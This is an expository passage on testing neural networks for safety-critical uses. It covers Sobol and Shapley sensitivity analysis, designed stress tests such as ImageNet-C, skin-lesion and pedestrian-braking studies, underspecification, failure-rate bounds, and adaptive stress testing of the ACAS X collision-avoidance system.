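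There are d + 2 tables, so the analysis takes N(d + 2) runs. With N = 1,000, the braking network needs 5,000 runs, which take almost no time. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026) used N = 8,192 on a model of vehicle radio links and still found the computation trivial, because the model was a set of formulas. But if each run were a one-minute driving simulation, 5,000 runs would take three and a half days.

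Analysts can reduce the computation by treating several inputs as one group, which lowers d, or by analysing a fast approximation of the model, called a surrogate. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) use existing runs instead in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*. Their method sorts the runs into bins by the value of xᵢ and compares the average output variance within the bins to the overall variance. If the variance within the bins is relatively small, xᵢ has a high first-order index. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so they could analyse neural network models with more than 10,000 inputs. They estimated only first-order indices because total indices need far more samples.

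The choice of bins can bias the result. With two equal bins, the estimate for x2 in the braking network settles at 0.24 instead of 0.34, regardless of the number of runs. Ten bins give 0.34. Portone and colleagues also show that noise can dominate with many unimportant inputs. In one test with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples, the estimated indices added up to far more than 1, which is impossible for the true values. Portone and colleagues therefore screen out any index too small to distinguish from zero.

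### Sobol indices for real networks

An image has too many pixels for the A and B method to treat each as an input. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the image into regions and gives each region a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far it fades towards a plain background. The Sobol indices of these numbers rank the regions by importance, and the difference between first-order and total indices shows which regions matter only in combination. In a picture of a lynx, for example, the tips of the ears mattered to the classifier only when an eye was visible. Occlusion, which covers one region at a time, would tend to miss this interaction.

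Fel and colleagues reported that their method's explanations were at least as good as those of the best existing methods and took about half as many runs of the network. Their indices are global only in a limited sense, because they cover every way of fading parts of a photograph, but only for one photograph at a time.

More recent work varies physical conditions instead of image regions. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, tested a network that sorts photographs of weld seams into good welds and five kinds of defect. They made 1,000 versions of one photograph, scaling its brightness by a factor between 0 and 2, rotating it by up to 30 degrees either way and tilting it by up to 20. They then fitted a polynomial surrogate to the network's output and calculated the indices from its coefficients.

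| Factor | Index alone | Total index, including interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Brightness | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Rotation | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The total indices here are sums of the shares that Bahr and colleagues list. Their text gives 0.03 as the influence of brightness and of rotation, but their table lists 0.03 as the interaction between the two. Interactions account for 35% of the variance, so a one-at-a-time test would have missed about a third of it.

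If the ranking held for other photographs, a factory would probably do best to fix the camera angle first, but Bahr and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that it holds. A Sobol index also measures only an input's share of the variation in the output, so tilt could account for most of that variation even if the network's classification of the weld never changed.

Bahr and colleagues also studied a network that BMW uses to check that workers have fitted the right emblem to a car, using 100 real photographs taken under different lighting and at different angles. The interaction between brightness and rotation had the largest share, 0.40, against 0.37 for rotation and 0.23 for brightness. The surrogate had a relative error of 0.23, so the order of the top two is doubtful. The large interaction is still a good reason to test lighting and angle together. They suggest using such results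 to make the emblem network more resilient to lighting, but don't report doing so.

*Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) analysed a small network that predicts from eight clinical measurements whether a patient has diabetes, and the work led to a change to the model. Glucose, body mass index and age ranked highest. The analysis used up to 65,536 sample points. If that is N in the formula above, the first-order and total indices took about 655,000 runs, and the pairwise interactions, which were also calculated, would have needed more.

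Miao and Matveev then retrained the network on those three measurements plus insulin. It classified about 80% of the 200 test patients correctly, compared with 82.5% for the original, a difference of five patients. A network trained on the other four measurements classified only 69% correctly. This suggests that a screening test could use only the first four measurements, although 200 patients is a small sample for that decision.

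Their data also raise doubts about the indices. Three of the five patients whose records they print have an insulin level of 0, and one has a skin thickness of 0. These zeros are presumably missing measurements, since no living patient has a skin thickness of 0. If so, the insulin index may partly reflect which patients had the test. The standard sampling method also draws each measurement independently, so it can pair an age of 21 with 12 pregnancies.

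Engineers have also used sensitivity results to make decisions about other kinds of model. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) used Sobol indices to help choose which of more than 500 parameters to keep updating in a computer model of a nuclear reactor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends global analysis for its broader view, but its worked example uses local analysis to limit how much faster a car may travel than traffic in neighbouring lanes. Local analysis is reasonable if the dangerous scenario is already known and only the threshold remains to be set.

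### Inputs that vary together

Sobol indices are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, as when fog degrades two cameras on the same car. As an extreme case, suppose x2 and x3 in the braking network always have the same value. The variance of y rises from 7/12 to 49/48, and knowing either signal removes 45/49 of it. The first-order indices of x2 and x3 are therefore both 0.92, which add up to more than 1. Their total indices are both zero, because each signal is fixed once the other is known. Someone who looked only at the total indices would discard both signals.

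The simplest remedy is to group correlated inputs and calculate one index for each group. Here the index is 0.92 for x2 and x3 together and 0.08 for x1. As Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) point out in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, grouping gives no information about the individual inputs.

Shapley effects divide the group's share among its members, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings fairly. An input's Shapley effect is the extra share of the variance it explains when it is added to the set of known inputs, averaged over every possible order of adding them. In the fog example, whichever of x2 and x3 is added first accounts for the whole 45/49 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.46. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. With the original independent inputs, x2 and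 x3 split their interaction equally, and the Shapley effects of x1, x2 and x3 are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7.

Calculating Shapley effects requires much more computation as the number of input combinations grows. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) shows that a surrogate model can keep the amount of computation reasonable.

Shapley effects can also assign importance to an input the network doesn't use. Suppose an engineer replaced x3 with a second copy of x2 inside the braking formula. While the two signals stay equal, every output is the same as before, so x3 still gets a Shapley effect of 0.46 even though the network no longer uses it. Shapley effects are therefore suitable for finding which signals carry information about the output in normal use. To find out what happens when only one camera fails, the tester has to vary the signals separately, even if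 such combinations are rare on the road.

### Wrong input ranges

A global index can mislead if the tester chooses the wrong input ranges or probabilities. If the tester sampled x2 and x3 only from 0 to 0.5, the second neuron would never turn on. The Sobol index would then be exactly 1 for x1 and exactly 0 for x2 and x3, with no sampling error to alert the tester to the problem.

Saltelli and colleagues mainly criticize one-at-a-time methods, but they also warn that analysts may adjust the input ranges until the results look acceptable. An honest range can leave the output embarrassingly uncertain. They recommend an audit to check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainty in the inputs.

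For a safety-critical network, the ranges should come from the operational design domain, and the probabilities from measurements of real use where they exist. The ±180 degree rotations in the BMW test, for instance, make sense only if an emblem could appear upside down in front of the camera. Repeating the analysis with other plausible ranges is also worthwhile. If the ranking changes, better data on the ranges may be more useful than more runs.

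### Inputs that drive rare failures

Even with the right ranges, variance is a poor guide to rare failures. The braking network commands more than 3.9 m/s² only if x1 exceeds 0.9. The second neuron's output is at most 1, so x2 and x3 together contribute at most 3 m/s², and x1 must supply the rest. But x1 has the lowest Sobol index of the three inputs, so an engineer who used the index to decide which input to ignore would choose the one that must be high in every such failure.

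The remedy is to analyse the failure itself. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe target sensitivity analysis, which replaces y with a variable that is 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise, then calculates the same indices as before. For the braking network with independent inputs, the results are quite different:

| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index of y | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
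| Total Sobol index of the failure | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| First-order Sobol index of the failure | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Shapley effect on y | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Shapley effect on the failure | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

All three signals now matter almost equally, because a failure needs all three to be high at once. For the same reason, the first-order indices are close to zero. Even if x1 is 0.95, a failure is still very unlikely. Anyone who calculated only first-order indices would conclude that none of the signals had much to do with the failure.

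Estimating these indices by plain random sampling takes many runs because most runs don't fail. In *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012), 600,000 points were enough for good estimates of the total indices of a test function that fails about 1.4% of the time. The same number of random runs of the braking network would contain about 11 failures. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) uses importance sampling, which draws more runs from regions where failures are likely and then corrects for that bias.

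*Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) describes how to calculate sensitivity indices from failures that a search has already found, with almost no extra computation, even when the inputs are correlated. With many inputs, though, the method works well only for first-order indices and small groups of inputs, so it would be least helpful for failures that need several inputs to be extreme together.

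Another approach is to change one input's distribution and measure how the probability of failure changes. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) attributes such measures to Lemaître, whose 2014 dissertation it describes as the first systematic study of target sensitivity analysis. These measures are often easier to act on than a share of variance. Capping x1 at 0.9 in the braking network reduces the variance of y by less than 1%, but it makes a command above 3.9 m/s² impossible. Capping x2 at 0.96 would also prevent such commands, so an engineer could choose whichever cap interferes less with ordinary braking.

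## Which operating conditions degrade performance?

A designed stress test can measure whether a pedestrian detector still finds enough pedestrians in fog. Engineers choose the difficult conditions in advance, measure performance in each, and compare the results with a requirement. A Sobol index can show that fog accounts for much of the variation in the detector's output, but not whether the detector meets that requirement. Automated searches can look for failures that nobody thought to list, but it is clear which conditions a designed test covered.

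ISO/IEC's 2025 draft on statistical methods, which is still open to change, describes how to build such a test. It starts with the ODD.

### Choosing the conditions

In one approach, which the draft calls top-down, engineers divide the intended domain into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for an automated vehicle. Weather then divides into fog, rain and snow. Each item becomes a perturbation, a defined change with several levels of severity that testers can apply to recorded inputs or reproduce on a test track. Fog might have one level with 200 metres of visibility and another with 100. Physical units are useful because engineers can check them against weather records and the limits of the ODD.

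In the bottom-up approach, engineers collect failures from the field and look for conditions they had not listed. This can reveal hazards that few people would think of, but only after something has gone wrong. The draft recommends working top-down at the start of a project and revising the list from the bottom up during development.

Testers also need to know which conditions are inside the domain. The draft's example is a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. Background chatter is inside the domain, so failing to cope with it is a fault in the recogniser. Austrian German is outside the domain, but testing it shows users what to expect if they use the recogniser for it anyway. When a condition is outside the domain, the right response may be to detect the problem and hand control to a person. If so, testers should measure how often the system does this.

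### Measuring the drop

The simplest result is the performance drop, the difference between a network's performance in normal conditions and under the perturbation. The draft requires testers to set and justify a threshold before the assessment. Otherwise they could pick one that the network already meets. ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the first part of the same series, is looser and lets testers add or modify metrics after a network misses its objective. That is reasonable when the original test was badly planned, but the original threshold and result should stay on record.

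The requirement should set a minimum level of performance as well as a limit on how far performance may drop. A detector that finds 60% of pedestrians in clear weather and 58% in fog has a smaller drop than one that goes from 98% to 94%, but it is far more dangerous.

Suppose a detector finds 98% of pedestrians in clear weather and must find at least 92% in every condition, which allows a drop of 6 percentage points. The figures in this table are invented.

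| Pedestrians found (%), invented figures | No glare | Moderate glare | Strong glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| Light fog | 97 | 95 | 90 |
| Dense fog | 96 | 91 | 84 |

Dense fog alone lowers the detection rate by 2 points and strong glare alone lowers it by 3, so the detector passes both tests. With both present, the rate falls to 84%, whereas it would be 93% if the two effects added up. The detector also fails under two milder combinations, although it passes under each condition alone. This is the same kind of interaction as the one between x2 and x3 in the braking network. The draft requires testers to measure each perturbation separately where possible, then to test meaningful combinations, which would exclude heavy snow in a heatwave.

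Averages can hide a weak subgroup. Suppose the 95% for light fog and moderate glare comes from 900 adults, of whom the detector found 873, and 100 children, of whom it found 77. The average passes, but the detector misses almost a quarter of the children. With 100 children, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so even the top of the range is well below 92%. A report should give the worst subgroup's result and size beside the average. If testers check dozens of small subgroups, one will probably look bad by chance, so they should repeat the test on new data before drawing a conclusion.

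The mix of subgroups can also change after deployment. Near a school, 40% of pedestrians might be children, and the same detector would then find only 89% of pedestrians overall. In a similar example from the draft, developers test a speech recogniser on equal numbers of men and women, then use it where 80% of speakers are men.

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. If fog makes a detector miss 20 pedestrians that it had found and find 20 that it had missed, the measured drop in performance is zero. To detect such changes, testers need minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition under test. They can then report the percentage of pairs that fail. If the output is required to stay the same, they don't need to know the correct answer.

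### Too many combinations

Ten conditions with three levels each have 59,049 combinations. Pairwise testing reduces the number by requiring only that every level of each condition appears at least once with every level of each other condition. About 15 tests are enough for ten conditions. Four conditions have 81 combinations but need only nine tests:

| Test | Fog | Glare | Speed (km/h) | Pedestrian's clothing |
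|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 30 | Dark |
| 2 | None | Moderate | 50 | Reflective |
| 3 | None | Strong | 70 | Light |
| 4 | Light | None | 50 | Light |
| 5 | Light | Moderate | 70 | Dark |
| 6 | Light | Strong | 30 | Reflective |
| 7 | Dense | None | 70 | Reflective |
| 8 | Dense | Moderate | 30 | Light |
| 9 | Dense | Strong | 50 | Dark |

Test 9 would expose the interaction between dense fog and strong glare, but it would not show that those two conditions were responsible, because it includes six pairs of conditions. Testers would have to identify the cause by starting from Test 9 and changing one condition at a time.

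The method works well for conventional software when a fault depends on only one or two settings, but a neural network's failures may depend on more. Suppose testers set each of the braking network's three signals to 0, 0.5 or 1 and combine them using the first three columns of the table. The highest command in the nine tests is 3 m/s², below the 3.9 m/s² limit. However, the network commands 4 m/s² when all three signals are at 1, which none of the nine tests covers. Testing all 27 combinations would find this failure. With more conditions, a sensible compromise is to cover all pairs and then add every three-way combination of the conditions that came closest to the threshold.

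### A standard set of corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark whose design much of the later work on image classifiers follows. Hendrycks and Dietterich used software to apply 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each corruption has five levels of severity. Networks were not supposed to be trained on these corruptions before being tested.

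Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, an older network, as a baseline. For each corruption, they added up a network's error rates at the five severity levels and divided by AlexNet's total. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. A lower mCE is better.

| Network | Error on clean images (%) | mCE | Brightness | Fog | Glass blur |
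|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 97 | 97 | 103 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 75 | 84 | 99 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 57 | 66 | 89 |

SqueezeNet was slightly better than AlexNet on clean images and slightly worse on corrupted ones. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, but its mean corruption error (mCE) was only 23% lower. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much each network's error rose from its clean level, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet. Performance on corrupted images had improved mainly because the networks had become better overall.

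An mCE is more useful for comparing networks than for deciding whether one is good enough, because it does not predict performance in service. It gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, though a car in a dry country may rarely drive in snow, and the benchmark applies them one at a time.

### Skin photographs

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) stress-tested networks that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The networks performed as well as dermatologists or better on the usual measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen mole.

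Young and colleagues then rotated and flipped the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. Depending on the test set, these changes led to a wrong answer for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 0.014, but a doctor needs a yes or no, and a small change can reverse the answer if the probability is close to the decision threshold. Developers routinely train networks on rotated and brightened copies of images to prevent such errors, but this evidently doesn't always work.

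Repeat photographs of the same lesion caused more problems. In one set from a remote dermatology service, 24 of the 79 lesions with several photographs got inconsistent answers. Clinic staff had taken these photographs during routine work, and no software had altered them.

The networks were also overconfident. On the same service's photographs, the representative network was right 77.2% of the time, although its performance on the developers' validation data implied 90.7%. Young and colleagues then ran an out-of-domain test with photographs of two skin conditions absent from the training data. The network's confidence that these were melanoma was about as high as for real melanomas. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore miss many of the cases the network was not trained to handle.

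The review *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer* warns that testing only on internal data often overestimates performance, and it calls stress testing necessary. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* treats a change of smartphone as a stress condition because phones differ in resolution and clinics differ in lighting and viewing distance. The chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues found that newer models changed some correct answers after an image swap that should have made no difference.

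### Pedestrian braking at night

Automatic emergency braking systems apply the brakes when they detect a pedestrian in the car's path. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 car models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing its path. They varied the street lighting (0, 10 or 20 lux) and the mannequin's clothing, which was black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints.

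The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2% of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The results for the Mazda show how strongly the two conditions interacted:

| Mazda CX-5, average speed reduction (%) | 0 lux | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black clothing | 30 | 31 | 84 |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53 | 58 | 62 |
| Black with reflective strips | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The brightest lighting made a large difference for black clothing, a small one for the reflective jacket and none for the reflective strips. With white clothing, the car slowed by about 34% whatever the lighting. The Honda did not slow at all for either kind of reflective clothing. Reflective strips at the joints help human drivers recognise a walking person, so a tester reasoning from human vision would have expected the Honda to slow for them.

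Kidd and Spivey ran at most three trials per condition and stopped early when a car repeatedly failed to respond or repeatedly came almost to a stop, so these percentages are not crash rates. The contrasts between the cars are still too large to dismiss.

Earlier IIHS ratings did not predict these results. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, IIHS had rated the Forester "superior" and the CR-V "advanced" for night-time pedestrian braking in tests using mannequins in black shirts and blue trousers. Clothing can't be the only reason for the CR-V's poor results, because the car also failed to slow for a mannequin in black under low beams with no street lighting.

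The strips in this test were on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on fluorescent material. Kidd and Spivey left that case for future research. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested it in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), using a fluorescent shirt and trousers that meet the strictest US standard for high-visibility clothing. AAA drove four newer cars toward a mannequin crossing the road, five times in each condition. At night, the cars used low beams with no street lighting.

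| Collisions avoided, out of 5 | Day, standard clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four cars | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

These four models have improved at night. Their earlier versions avoided none of 16 collisions in AAA's 2019 night-time tests, compared with 12 of 20 here. High-visibility clothing, which road workers wear, helped slightly at night on average, but the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five night runs with such clothing.

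Five runs are too few to be sure that the clothing caused the failures. If clothing had no effect, there would still be about a 22% chance that both of the Accord's successful night runs were with standard clothing. With high-visibility clothing, the Accord succeeded in 5 out of 5 runs by day and 0 out of 5 at night, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance. The CR-V failed with reflective clothing in the IIHS tests, which makes it more plausible that clothing affected the Accord too.

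It is unknown how far neural networks caused these failures. All three cars in the IIHS tests used cameras and two also had radar. Kidd and Spivey do not say whether the detectors were neural networks, though these are common in such camera systems. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline that the software relies on, and conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are too brittle. Both sets of tests measured the whole car, so a missed pedestrian could be due to the camera, the detector or the rule for when to brake. In its daytime runs, for example, the Tesla warned the driver every time the pedestrian wore standard clothing but never braked automatically. In the three runs without a collision, it slowed enough only because the driver had lifted off the accelerator after the warning, as the test required.

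### Equal scores, different networks

Two networks with the same test score can respond quite differently to stress. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many networks that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data, but differ in other ways.

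For example, suppose the braking network's inputs x2 and x3 come from two cameras that always agreed in the training data. Three formulas then fit the data equally well, because they give the same output whenever x2 = x3. The table shows what happens at x1 = 0.5 when both cameras should read 0.8 but one fails and reads zero.

| Formula | Both cameras work | Camera for x2 fails | Camera for x3 fails |
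|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 3 max(0, x2 + x3 − 1) | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 + 3 max(0, 2x2 − 1) | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| x1 + 3 max(0, 2x3 − 1) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

No ordinary test could tell these formulas apart, and the random starting weights might decide which one training produced.

To look for this in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only details such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 scored close to 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet images, with a spread of about 0.1 points. They then ran such copies through stress tests suited to each application. They found evidence that copies with nearly equal ordinary scores behaved differently in these tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

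The problem also occurs in linear models. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 1,000 linear models on a mainly British population to predict eye pressure from genetic data. The models did about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so results on British people were almost useless for choosing a model that would transfer.

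Underspecification differs from a fault in the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault, and the remedy is better data. If instead only some retrained copies fail a stress test, developers can choose one that passes. They then need a new stress test to verify it, because the best of fifty copies may have scored well partly by chance.

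*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a method by Hinns and colleagues that applies feature attribution, the kind of local analysis used in saliency maps, to several models from the same training process. If the models' explanations for the same prediction differ, this suggests that the data did not determine which inputs a model should use.

A stress-test result therefore applies only to the specific weights tested. Developers should repeat the test if they retrain the network, even on the same data. The 2025 draft also recommends rechecking the thresholds when engineers move a network to hardware with different numerical precision.

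### Are artificial perturbations realistic?

Adding fog to a photograph with software is much easier than waiting for a foggy day, but artificial fog may not affect a network in the same way as real fog. ImageNet-C's fog is a randomly generated cloud pattern laid over the picture. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and an ordinary photograph doesn't record distance.

Some evidence supports the objection. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work by Vasiljevic and colleagues, who found that further training on one type of blur did not make networks robust to other types. Training on artificial blur may well not make a network robust to a dirty lens either.

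In the skin-lesion tests on remote dermatology photographs, software changes to the images produced inconsistent answers for 16 of 101 lesions (16%), while repeat photographs did so for 24 of 79 (30%). Testing with software changes alone would have underestimated the rate of inconsistent answers by about half. The comparison is rough, because only some of the lesions had repeat photographs, and these could also differ in angle and magnification, which the software changes did not imitate.

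Artificial tests can also be too harsh. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an argument that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it treats every corrupted image as the first of its kind that the model has seen. A car that drives into fog receives thousands of foggy images in a row, so its software could adapt to them. The argument holds only if the software does adapt, and the first few seconds of fog would still be difficult.

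Paired recordings are the best check on artificial fog. Testers can film the same mannequins on the same road in clear weather and in fog, then add artificial fog to the clear recording. If real fog lowers detection by 8 points and artificial fog by only 3, the artificial fog is too mild. If both lower it by 8 points but the detector misses different mannequins, the artificial fog is about as difficult as real fog but causes different failures, so a pass in it is poor evidence about performance in real fog. After this comparison, engineers can screen many combinations of conditions in software and reserve track tests for those closest to the threshold.

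Track tests have a similar weakness because they use mannequins in place of real pedestrians. Testing organisations standardise the mannequins so that results are comparable, but Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage manufacturers to design detectors too narrowly around them. They recommend varying the mannequins' clothing.

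## How are rare failures found, and how often do they occur?

Designed stress tests cover only the conditions that someone chose in advance, and a failure may need a combination that nobody chose. The braking network exceeds its 3.9 m/s² limit only in one small corner of the input space, where all three signals are close to 1. To measure that corner, let a, b and c be the amounts by which x1, x2 and x3 fall short of 1. Near the corner, y = 4 − a − 3b − 3c, so the command is unsafe when

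a + 3b + 3c < 0.1

The points that satisfy this condition form a small pyramid, with edges of 0.1, 1/30 and 1/30 along the three axes. Its volume is 1/6 × 0.1 × 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/54,000. Every combination of signals is equally likely in this example, so 1/54,000 is also the probability of an unsafe command.

Random testing is a poor way to find a corner this small. The probability that 10,000 independent tests all miss it is (1 − 1/54,000)^10,000, or about 83%.

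### What a run of passes can show

Ten thousand passes are still evidence that failures are fairly rare. If a system fails with probability p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n failure-free tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is 16 times the braking network's true rate.

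Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 54,000 would take 162,000 passes in a row. The braking network would probably not manage that, because at its true rate it would fail three times on average in that many tests. A system needs to be considerably safer than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One failure among the n tests raises the bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the operational profile, which describes how likely each condition is in real use. Ten thousand consecutive video frames from one drive don't qualify, since nearly all of them show the same road in the same weather. The network must also stay fixed. If engineers retrain it after a failure, the count restarts from zero.

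### Searching for a likely failure

A search can use the result of each simulation to choose the next one. Adaptive stress testing (AST) does this for systems that run over a series of time steps, such as a car approaching a crossing. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the search as a sequential decision problem, in which each choice affects what can happen next. The simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. At each step, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a move by another driver, and the simulator computes the system's response. The tester defines beforehand what counts as a failure, and the run ends when one occurs or time runs out.

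Some failure is nearly always possible. An oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment, and no automated driver could avoid it. AST therefore aims for the most likely path to a failure. The likelihood of a path is the product of p(x | s) over its steps, where x is the disturbance, s is the state of the simulation and p comes from a model of how often such disturbances occur. The searching program collects rewards along the way:

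| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | A constant, zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d measures how far the run was from a failure |
| Any earlier step | log p(x \| s) |

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total. The program can use the miss distance d to measure its progress toward a failure before it has found one.

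Suppose a car hits a pedestrian if the errors in three successive distance readings add up to 3 metres. Each error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so its log likelihood is −e²/2, leaving out a constant. One error of 3 metres and two perfect readings have a total log likelihood of −4.5. Three errors of 1 metre have a total of −1.5, which makes that sequence about 20 times as likely. A filter that rejects isolated outliers would prevent the collision caused by one large error, but not the more likely one caused by three small errors.

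The penalty for missing has to be large enough that a harmless run scores lower than a collision. With d in metres, a harmless run with perfect readings that misses the pedestrian by 2 metres scores −2, while the collision with one large error scores −4.5. A program that had found only those two runs would return the harmless one. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large gap between the rewards for failing and missing, so that the program prioritizes finding a failure over finding a likely one.

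This reward treats all failures as equally severe. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) modifies it to account for severity as well as likelihood, which makes sense when a prediction can be slightly or badly wrong.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, can then maximise the total reward. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which treats the possible sequences of disturbances as a branching tree. It spends more simulations on branches that have earned high rewards or that it has seldom tried. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. In simulations of automated driving, this method found failures that were more likely to occur than those tree search found,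 and it found them more efficiently.

### Near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues applied AST to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the FAA was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. The failure they searched for was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

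ACAS X selects its advice from tables of numbers that engineers calculate in advance, so Lee and colleagues did not test a neural network. Researchers have tried to prove properties of neural networks that imitate the tables of ACAS Xu, the version for drones.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the search program could not save a promising situation and return to it. Lee and colleagues instead had the program choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the program could return to any situation by replaying the seeds that led to it. The seeds determined how the simulated pilots flew when they had no advice. Once they had advice, they followed it perfectly after a delay of five seconds, or three seconds for later changes to it.

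Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found a near collision in 18. They sampled the aircraft's starting positions from a statistical model based on radar records to give situations likely to end in a near collision. In 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs each, they found near collisions in 25. When they gave tree search and plain random simulation the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found no near collisions.

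Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, the system advised a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. The system later reversed its advice, but too late. In other cases, a pilot first flew against the advice or suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered these cases very rare in operation, and most of the failures needed several unlucky factors at once.

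The most useful result came from the three-aircraft searches. Aircraft with the system coordinate in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system instructed all three to follow the same climb rate. They did so and drew closer with no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem and were working on it. The result is therefore a good check on the method, because the search found a real design weakness without any information about the design.

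Lee and colleagues extended the method to compare two systems, ACAS X and TCAS, by running them in parallel simulations and rewarding the search when one failed and the other did not. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. The search kept up to ten paths per encounter, so some of these are variations on the same event. A fairer comparison is the number of different starting situations, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS.

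The same comparison would suit a neural network that developers have just retrained. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with nearly equal test scores can behave differently under stress. A parallel search would directly target situations that only the new version gets wrong.

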